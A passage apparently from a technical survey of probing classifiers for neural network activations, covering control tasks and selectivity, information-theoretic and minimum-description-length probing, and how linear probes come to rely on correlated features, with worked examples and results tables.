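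A simplified example with two labels shows why it matters that every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. Suppose a text contains 1,500 words, each occurring 100 times, and all occurrences of a word have almost the same 1,024-dimensional activation. If each occurrence got its own random label, the probe would have to fit 150,000 labels, far more than its separation capacity of 2,050, and it couldn't predict the labels of new occurrences. If all occurrences of a word share a label, the probe in effect has only 1,500 points to separate. By Cover's count, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate them, and it will then also label new occurrences of the same words correctly.

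Real activations also vary with context, so control accuracy depends on how tightly the occurrences of each word cluster. It can therefore differ between two layers with the same number of dimensions, although the VC dimension is the same for both. Control accuracy also depends on weight decay and the amount of training data, neither of which changes the family's VC dimension. Low control accuracy does not rule out high accuracy on other labellings, because a probe that is poor at memorising words might still be good at memorising speakers or topics.

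The 35 groupings of eight conditions discussed earlier resemble a control task, because a classifier could succeed on held-out examples by learning an arbitrary label for each condition. A control task labels thousands of words instead of eight conditions. There are too many possible labellings to try, so researchers usually sample one.

### The case for the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should prefer simple probes. Their argument starts from the premise that probing should measure how much information a representation R carries about a label T. The natural measure is mutual information,

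I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits.

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper bound on it. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. On new data, it equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is at most the true mutual information.

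For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits. Using activations from a multilingual version of BERT, Pimentel and colleagues' probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe would have a higher cross-entropy and give a lower figure for the same activations. It follows that a researcher should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is, because restricting the probe can only loosen the estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes the labels and a probe that has learned the task, because a probe can't learn to predict the labels from information the activations don't contain.

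By the data-processing inequality, a computation can't add information about a label, so activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, which is plausible for vectors of real numbers. The sentence can then in principle be recovered from the activations, so they contain exactly as much information as the sentence. We could therefore learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

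They also criticised control tasks. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that stores each training word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unseen words. If 4% of test words are new and the guess is right for 15% of them, the table's accuracy is 96.6%. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though learning a language requires a great deal of memorisation. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but has only one control tag.

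Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing the activations instead of the labels. They compared BERT's activations with vectors that are the same for every occurrence of a word, and called the difference in information the gain. On part-of-speech tags, the gain over one such set of word vectors, fastText, was positive in only five of eleven languages, and was less than 9% of H(T). On grammatical relations, the gain was positive in all eleven, and was at most 12%.

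In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information about the label than fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. But in Turkish, the probe had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to how hard it is to learn from a limited training set. So even a search for the best probe, which trained 50 models per estimate, partly measured how easy the information was to learn.

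In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. Cross-entropy equals H(T) − I(T; R) plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, so a low value can come from more information or from a better-fitting probe. They also argued that random labels and replaced activations are equivalent controls. But their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the activations, which isn't true of a tag that depends on the word. Their experiments also give the equivalence little support. Across more than 10,000 settings per language, the rank correlation between the criteria based on the two controls was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because two measures based on the same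 kind of control correlated about as weakly.

### Information that a probe can use

The argument for using the best probe is sound if a researcher wants to measure mutual information. But mutual information is the same for every layer, and for an encrypted copy of the text. Most researchers want to know whether the network has made the information easy to use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

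Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. Choose a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can approach when predicting Y from X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest when it can't see X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic-regression probes, it measures what such probes can extract.

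Suppose an activation has two independent entries, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is positive when a = b. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But the positive cases lie at opposite corners of a square, so a logistic-regression probe can do no better than give every case a probability of one half, and its usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer does part of the computation by adding the product ab as a third entry, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, but the probe can now read the label from that entry, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

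Linear probes on each layer can show where a network makes a distinction linearly available, a use that the objection leaves out. A sufficiently powerful probe could not show this, because it would succeed at every layer.

A probe family's capacity also affects how accurately a researcher can estimate usable information from a sample. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error using the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can match random signs on a sample of a given size. A larger family can extract more usable information but generally needs more data for a reliable estimate. For linear regression with bounded weights, the bound depends on the lengths of the weights, inputs and outputs but not on d, much like the margin bounds for classifiers.

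The definition does not specify which family of predictors to use. Linear predictors are a natural choice if later parts of the network read the activation through weighted sums, but a network can also use information in other forms, as in the modular-division example of Saurez and colleagues.

### Counting the bits

The definition of usable information assumes that the best probe in the family is known. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort of finding it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, an ideal code can send that label in −log₂ p bits.

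Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so her message must give him enough information to reproduce it. Online coding does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first few labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch while Bob uses it to decode. After each batch, they retrain on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the full set.

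For the running example of 100 sentences with two labels, the table compares truth labels with a control task that the probe eventually learns equally well. For simplicity, we assume that the probe gives every correct label in a batch the same probability.

| Sentences sent | Training sentences available | Probability of correct label: truth | Bits: truth | Probability of correct label: control | Bits: control |
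|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| 41–100 | 40 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| Total | | | 20.7 | | 39.2 |

In the last batch, the probe predicts both sets of labels equally well. The control labels still take almost twice as many bits, because the probe needed more examples to learn them. Without a probe, either set would take 100 bits.

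Labels that can't be learned may take more than 100 bits to encode. If the probe fits a few random labels perfectly and then predicts new ones with 90% confidence, it will still be right only half the time. Each new label then takes about 1.7 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if the probe predicted with 50% confidence. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes a time-series model and uses code length as a check, since a selective probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for control labels.

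Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word embedding, which does not depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real | Online code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
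| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones. That makes sense, because a word's control tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on context that layer 0 doesn't contain. The real tags still had a much shorter code. At this layer, control accuracy exceeded real accuracy in eight of the ten probe designs, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

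Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes hidden units that add more bits than they save in encoding the labels. At layer 1, the trained probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the control tags. Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance how small the probe should be.

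Description length and selectivity are both still needed because they can favour different layers. The real tags had the shortest code at layer 1, which means they were easiest to learn from that layer. Selectivity was higher at layer 2 with this probe too, so memorised word identities were a less plausible explanation for the probe's success there.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that online code length has no explicit penalty for the model's complexity and counts only the log loss on predictions made during learning. Two learning algorithms for the same probe family can therefore give different lengths. To compare datasets of different sizes, *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the length without a probe by the length with one. In the example above, this compression score would be 4.8 for truth and 2.6 for the control.

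### What success with a larger probe means

A probe with hidden units can compute a concept that the network has not computed. In the example with entries a and b, it could compute whether they are equal. A real case is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe could read whether a square held a black or a white piece, but a linear one could not. Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe worked if the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. The colour of a piece depends on that label and on whose turn it is, just as the label in the example depends on a and b.

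This suggests a reply to the argument from mutual information. The more a probe can compute for itself, the less its success shows about what the network has computed. Suppose a linear probe would succeed in 90% of cases where the network makes a concept linearly available and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. Its success then multiplies the odds that the concept is linearly available by nine. If a larger probe would succeed in 99% and 80% of those cases, its success multiplies the odds by only about 1.24. The larger probe's failure is more informative, though, because it divides the odds by 20, while the linear probe's failure divides them by nine.

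The problem also arises in causal abstraction. This method looks for a map between a network's activations and the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, and tests the map by changing the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex maps achieved near-perfect matches in every network tested, even those that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network.

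The problem remains even when the map is restricted to linear functions. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. With more flexible maps, one possible error was that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because networks may represent some variables nonlinearly.

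Hewitt and Liang's experiments include a smaller example of a probe that may have computed too much. Their larger probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspect that it combined separate signs of "proper noun" and "plural" in a way that the linear probe could not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall, so the simpler one would mislead researchers more often. Both points could be right, because the larger probe's accuracy makes it a better tagger but doesn't show that the network itself had combined the two signs.

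Selectivity can catch some of these false successes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict an object's colour from activations in six language models. In one Llama model, the correct colour was among the probe's ten highest-scoring answers 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% with control labels. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by listing common ones. In all six models the control probe did as well as the real one or better, and the paper rejected all six results.

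### When control accuracy ranks probes misleadingly

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which this reasoning fails. They put the probing question in GPT-2's input instead of attaching a classifier, and trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to elicit the answer, keeping GPT-2's own weights fixed. The table compares this method with two ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging, with results in per cent. The last column gives accuracy on real tags when the network's weights are random, which is meant to show how much the method learns by itself.

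| Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting ranks last by selectivity. But on the random network, its accuracy barely beat the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that prompting learned the least by itself.

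Li and colleagues resolved the conflict by also running the control task on the random network. Prompting's control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, and the other two methods' accuracy also fell. Much of the success on control tags had therefore depended on the trained network. Although the tags are random, each word always gets the same one, and GPT-2 provides plenty of information about words. Prompting can also use the network's own computations to look up a word's tag, which an external probe can't do.

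Control accuracy therefore measures the probe and the representation together. This makes it useful for comparing two layers with the same probe, as Hewitt and Liang did, but a difference in selectivity between two very different methods need not reflect how much each method can learn on its own.

### Choosing what to randomise

A control task measures one kind of memorisation, so its value depends on which inputs are grouped under the same random label. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels for the inputs. This leaves out the requirement that inputs in the same group always get the same label, which makes memorising the labels useful.

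To check whether a probe's capacity explained its accuracy, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each multiple-choice question a random answer letter and retrained the probe. But if each question appears only once, the letters of the training questions don't help a probe predict the letters of the held-out ones, so even a probe of unlimited capacity would score at chance. The control can detect a fault such as leakage between training and test data, but it can't measure how well the probe memorises.

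Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models in six languages and gave every word form a random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done. Probes could tell with high accuracy whether a word was, for example, singular or plural, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6. Probes for the lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share, also had high accuracy in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. This low selectivity is hard to interpret because a word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so looking up the word is a correct way to do the real task. A probe that looks up words perfectly will also do well on the control, whether or not the network groups "walk" with "walked".

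Some tasks depend on more than one word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked twelve properties during language model training, including how strongly a word is associated with the word before it. The control task for this property gave each pair of words its own random value, and the controls for three-word properties did the same for each triple. Random values for single words would have tested whether the probe could recognise a word, but the relevant shortcut was to recognise the whole phrase. However, longer phrases recur less often, so a probe has less to reuse on new text, and a low control score becomes less reassuring.

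In other tasks, the word is irrelevant. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled an activation "recovering" if this produced the correct answer, and trained probes to predict the label. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. They used two controls:

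- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but destroys any link to the particular question.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the origin control and 0.552 with the within-position control. The activations contain some information about position, but differences in success rate between positions explain very little of the score with the real labels. The origin control alone could not have shown how little they explain, because its random labels discard the actual success rates.

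*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied small networks that track a changing state, such as the nesting depth in a sequence of brackets. The depth changes by one at each bracket, so shuffling the labels individually would produce impossible jumps. A control for such a task could instead give each sequence the whole series of labels from a different sequence. This would keep the typical progression of labels and their relation to position, but break their connection to the input. A probe trained on these labels should do no better on held-out sequences than guessing from position.

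Sometimes a researcher can choose data that prevents the probe from memorising a label for each word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks based on words don't suit its letter-counting task, because a probe can't count a token's letters from the token's identity alone. This argument is convincing only if the test words are absent from the training data, because the number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry" never changes and a probe could memorise it like any other label.

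Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. The earlier probe that detects "not" is a counterexample. Suppose its true and false sentences are about cities, and the control task gives each city a random label. The probe's only weight is on an entry that encodes negation, so it scores about 95% on truth and about 50% on the control. Its selectivity is 45 points, although it detects only negation. A researcher who suspected this could instead label sentences in the control task by whether they contain "not". The probe would then score 100% on the control, which would show that it can detect negation. But a truth probe with 4,096 weights might also pass this test, whether or not it had used negation to predict truth.

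## How a probe learns a correlate in place of the concept

As the earlier negation probe showed, low capacity does not stop a probe from relying on a correlate. Training may select the correlate even when the concept is available. Suppose training selects whichever of two fixed probes makes fewer errors. One reads truth from the activation but is right only 90% of the time, because the layer encodes truth noisily. The other reads negation, which matches the labels 95% of the time. A family of two probes has a VC dimension of at most 1, so it can hardly fit labels by chance. But if the two probes' errors are independent, the negation probe makes fewer of them on 100 training sentences about nine times in ten, and on 1,000 sentences almost every time, so more data from the same source makes training more likely to select the wrong probe.

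Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured a real correlate of this kind, the probability that a language model assigns to a statement. For statements placing a city in a country, LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities had a correlation of 0.85 with truth. For Spanish–English translations, the correlation was 0.95. With "not" inserted, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely way to finish "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe that detected likely text would look like a truth probe on the first two sets and would tend to be wrong on the negated ones. LLaMA-2-13B's activations had a similar pattern. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations along the opposite direction. The two directions aligned only in later layers.

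A probe can even seem to detect a concept that the activations do not encode. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a network to recognise contradictions between two sentences, using only sentences without negation words, so encoding negation would not help with the task. They then trained a probe to detect negation. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%. Its accuracy rose as they increased the correlation, because the probe could use what the network encoded about contradiction.

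### A correlate that brings no gain in accuracy

In these cases, the correlate helps the probe make fewer mistakes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also prove that a probe can learn a correlate it does not need. Their Lemma 3.1 is about the probe with the widest margin, and it makes four assumptions:

1. The activation consists of two separate groups of coordinates, one for the concept and one for the correlate.
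2. The concept's coordinates alone separate the training labels perfectly.
3. Call the widest-margin probe that uses only the concept's coordinates the clean probe, and call the training examples closest to its hyperplane the margin points. Some weighting of the correlate's coordinates gives every margin point a score with the correct sign.
4. The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no offset.

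Under these assumptions, the widest-margin probe on the whole activation always gives some weight to the correlate.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let γ be its margin. Let u be a weight vector of length 1 on the correlate's coordinates that satisfies the third assumption. Rotating w towards u by an angle θ gives the weights cos θ·w + sin θ·u, which still have length 1. A margin point's distance from the hyperplane changes from γ to

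γ cos θ + s sin θ,

where s is its score from u multiplied by its label, which is positive. For a small angle, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2 and sin θ is about θ. The tilt therefore costs about γθ²/2 and gains about sθ, and the gain is larger if θ is small enough. All other examples started out farther away than γ, so a small enough tilt keeps them there. Every example is now more than γ from the hyperplane, which means that the clean probe did not have the widest margin.

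The correlate only has to agree with the labels on the margin points, and there may be very few of those.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let the first coordinate encode the concept and the second the correlate. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1).

The clean probe has weights (1, 0). It gives the positive examples scores of 1 and 3, so its margin is 1. Its margin points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the correlate has the same sign as the label.

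Tilting the probe by 45 degrees gives the weights (1, 1)/√2. Both positive examples then have a score of 2/√2 = √2, so the margin grows from 1 to √2. No hyperplane has a wider margin, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2√2 apart and need different labels. The widest-margin probe therefore weights the concept and the correlate equally.

If the four examples are equally common, the sign of the correlate matches the label exactly half the time, so it is useless for predicting labels by itself. The probe still gives the correlate as much weight as a coordinate that predicts the labels perfectly.

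Both probes classify every example from this distribution correctly, so a held-out test cannot distinguish them. Suppose that in new data the correlate is +2 or −2 at random, regardless of the label. The tilted probe's score is proportional to the sum of the two coordinates, so it gives (1, −2) a negative score even though the concept is present. The tilted probe mislabels a quarter of the new examples, while the clean probe still labels all of them correctly.

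Adding (1, −1) and its mirror image to the training set would have prevented this. These points are also margin points of the clean probe, and the correlate has the wrong sign there, so the third assumption fails. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept has only one coordinate, the widest-margin probe uses the correlate if and only if the third assumption holds.

### Which assumptions matter

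With more than one concept coordinate, the probe can use a correlate even when the third assumption fails. For example, suppose the positive examples are at (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, −1), where the last coordinate is the correlate, and the negative examples are at the same points with every sign flipped. The clean probe uses only the first coordinate and has a margin of 1. All four examples are margin points, and the correlate has opposite signs at the two positive ones. But weights proportional to (1, −0.4, 0.2) increase the margin to about 1.095. The probe gives the correlate no weight only if the correlate's values at the margin points cancel exactly, which is unlikely in real activations.

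The second assumption makes the lemma stronger because it is the most favourable case for the clean probe. If the concept's coordinates left some training examples on the wrong side, the correlate could also help by correcting them.

The first assumption is a simplification, because networks often represent two features in directions that are not perpendicular. A tilted probe may then be a good sign, as with the earlier probe for "cat", which was tilted so that it ignored "happy". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that a hyperplane's normal vector can differ from the feature's direction if another feature is correlated with it or not perpendicular to it. The angle between a probe and the concept's direction therefore doesn't show whether the probe is using another feature or cancelling it. Marks and Tegmark wanted the direction of truth itself, so they considered even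 the helpful tilt a defect of logistic regression.

### Other ways of fitting the probe

The lemma applies directly to hard-margin support vector machines. Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same hyperplane only as its penalty goes to zero or as gradient descent runs indefinitely. The penalty is a multiple of ‖w‖² added to the average loss. The table gives the ratio of the correlate's weight to the concept's weight in the two-dimensional example.

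| Method | All four examples equally common | 90% of each class at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Widest margin | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, penalty 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression, penalty 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Difference-in-means | 0 | 0.67 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, with a tiny correction | 1 | 1 |

When the examples are equally common, the correlate averages zero in both classes, so difference-in-means finds the clean probe. A strong penalty moves logistic regression toward the same probe. When 90% of the examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the class averages differ in both coordinates, and every method uses the correlate.

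Linear discriminant analysis behaves like the widest-margin probe here because it favours directions along which examples of the same class vary little. Within each class, the examples vary only along the direction (1, −1), so they don't vary at all along (1, 1).

Counterexamples also affect the methods differently. In the second column, moving 1% of each class to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) would reduce the widest-margin probe's ratio from 1 to 0. The difference-in-means probe's ratio would fall only from 0.67 to 0.65, because moving 1% of the examples barely changes an average.

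Penalties used in practice are not always small. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Apollo Research's recipe of standardising the activations and fitting logistic regression with a penalty strength of 10. It also computes difference-in-means on pairs of examples with and without a behaviour, which cancels whatever each pair shares, including topic and sentence structure if the pairs match on them. This cannot remove a correlate that changes with the behaviour in every pair, such as a "not" that appears only in the false sentences.

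### Strongly encoded correlates

Suppose the concept and the correlate agree in every training example, and an example with label y has activation (ay, cy). The widest-margin probe then has weights proportional to (a, c). If a new example has the concept but the opposite value of the correlate, its activation is (a, −c) and its score is proportional to a² − c². The probe classifies this example correctly if the network encodes the concept more strongly than the correlate (a² > c²), and incorrectly if it encodes the correlate more strongly.

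*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this preference. It rescales the activations to have the same variance in every direction and writes v_k for the probe's weight along the k-th principal component after rescaling. The original weight vector w has squared length ‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k, where λ_k is the original variance along that component. The same v_k therefore adds more to ‖w‖² when λ_k is small, so the widest-margin probe and logistic regression with a penalty on ‖w‖² both favor high-variance directions.

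Whitening, which applies this rescaling before training, removes the preference. The team tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Whitening increased the probe's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where contradictions correlate with negation words, perhaps because that correlate is not a high-variance feature.

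Standardising each coordinate separately was about 10 points worse on Waterbirds than leaving the activations unchanged. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because standardising also made the probes rely less on high-variance directions.

Whitening would not help in the worked example either. The widest-margin probe on whitened data minimises the sum of the squared scores while keeping every example's score at least 1 on the correct side. The tilted probe can give all four examples a score of exactly 1, so it is again the widest-margin probe. The clean probe's scores of 1 and 3 have a larger sum of squares.

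### Fewer examples than dimensions

Many hyperplanes fit the training data perfectly when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and the training algorithm determines which one the researcher gets.

With 100 training sentences and 4,096-dimensional activations, a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions is perpendicular to all the training activations. Adding any vector from this subspace to the probe's weight vector w leaves every training score unchanged. If w has no component in the subspace and the added vector is ten times as long as w, the new weight vector is 84 degrees from w, and the two probes could disagree on almost half of new sentences.

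Gradient descent from w = 0 avoids such vectors and approaches the widest-margin hyperplane. The popular optimiser Adam did not converge to it in an experiment on a simple dataset in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Adam scales the update to each weight by the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients can change as fast as those with large ones. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the smallest score relative to the largest single weight.

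The choice of optimizer can determine whether a probe learns the concept or a correlate. Suppose a network encodes the concept in one strong coordinate and a correlate in four weak ones, and the only training examples are (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and its negative, with the opposite label. Gradient descent finds weights proportional to (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), and Adam finds equal weights. Now take a new example, (3, −1, −1, −1, −1), that has the concept but the opposite value of the correlate. The gradient descent probe gives it a score proportional to 9 − 4 = 5, which is correct. The Adam probe gives it a score proportional to 3 − 4 = −1, so it classifies the example by the correlate.

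The result for Adam leaves out a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that, with the constant included, Adam first comes close to the hyperplane given by that result and moves towards gradient descent's only much later. The delay depends on how quickly the step size shrinks, so the probe also depends on that schedule and on when training stops. Batch size also affects the probe. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam ended up closer to gradient descent's solution when it processed one example at a time.

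The form of the penalty also affects which coordinates a probe seems to rely on. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 348,160 neuron features from Google's Gemma 3 4B to predict whether its answers were false. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, left between 4 and 10 neurons with nonzero weights, depending on the dataset. The team then ranked the neurons by their weights under an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When the L1 probe kept k neurons, at most a quarter of them were among the top k in this ranking. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron the L1 probe had left out, so many other neurons could have served almost as well.

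Extra dimensions also weaken the effect of counterexamples, the examples where the correlate and the label disagree. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which the correlate matched the label 90% of the time and was encoded five times as strongly as the concept. The remaining coordinates were noise. When there were few noise coordinates, the probe had to use the concept to fit the roughly 100 counterexamples. When there were many, it could rely heavily on the correlate and use the noise to fit the counterexamples individually. The noise is different in new examples, so the probe did badly on new counterexamples. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) argues that training favors this solution because fitting a small minority without the correlate takes a shorter weight vector than fitting the whole dataset without it.

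In this situation, lower capacity helps only if the training data contain counterexamples. A probe that cannot memorise them has to account for them in some other way.

### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much probes rely on correlates in a real network. They took activations from a late layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. At the network's usual input size, that layer produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 numbers per image. For each of 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings, they trained an unpenalized logistic-regression probe on 50 images containing the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 100 of each.

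All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly. With 100 points in 100,352 dimensions, this would be expected for almost any labels. On the test images, their average accuracy was 81%.

The team then trained a second probe for each object without showing it any positive examples:

1. They ran the first probe on further images that did not contain the object.
2. They collected 50 that it wrongly labelled as positive.
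3. They trained a new probe to separate these false positives from the first probe's original negative images.
4. They tested the new probe on the same task as the first, which was to detect the real object.

These false-positive probes were 74% accurate on average. The average cosine similarity between their weights and those of the original probes was 0.62. Probes for related objects, such as sinks and toilets (0.44), were less similar. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the original probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, and that probes can be accurate while relying entirely on them.

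### Testing the inference

The 74% figure is good evidence that a probe can detect an object that was absent from its training data. It is weaker evidence about correlates, because the second probe's positive examples were selected using the first probe.

Suppose the network encodes the concept in a single noisy number and there are no correlates. The number averages +1 for positive images and −1 for negative ones, with normally distributed noise that limits the first probe's accuracy to 81%. Its false positives are negative images in which the noise pushed the number above zero. If the second probe puts its cut-off halfway between the average false positive and the average negative image, its accuracy is also about 81%. The cosine similarity is 1 because there is only one direction to find. So the experiment would produce an even more striking result if the probe had found the right feature.

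The similarity of 0.62 has the same problem. The two probes share their negative images, and the second probe's positive images all scored highly on the first probe. Probes for sinks and toilets are not linked in this way, so they are a poor baseline. A better baseline would be a probe for the same object trained on new positive images and the same negatives.

False positives can also share real features with the concept. The false positives for dogs suggested that the probe responded to features of living animals. Fur and four legs are not unique to dogs, but a probe that uses them has learned something about what dogs look like. The paper calls a feature spurious if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. That definition would cover a car's wheels as well as the road under it. The false positives for cars featured roads and buildings, and those for buildings suggested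 that the sky was important. These examples fit the paper's conclusion much better than the dog example does.

The original probes also seem to have learned part of the concept. Moving activations in the dog probe's direction increased the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for how well a probe matches its concept. The measures do not depend on the false positives, and one gives better evidence for the paper's main claim.

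Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that lack the concept. The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from the part of the image containing the object. The evidence at each position is the sum of the activations there, each multiplied by its weight. Augmentation robustness compares activations before and after a change that should not affect the concept, such as flipping the image or replacing its background. If the activation changes by Δz and the probe's weight vector v has length 1, the score is the average of 1 − |v·Δz|/‖Δz‖.

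The table compares several probes trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images. The segmentation probe uses outlines of the objects to learn which positions should count as positive. The mixed probe's direction is the average of the segmentation probe's and the logistic-regression probe's. Pooled probes give each feature map a single weight, which applies at all 49 positions.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
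|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

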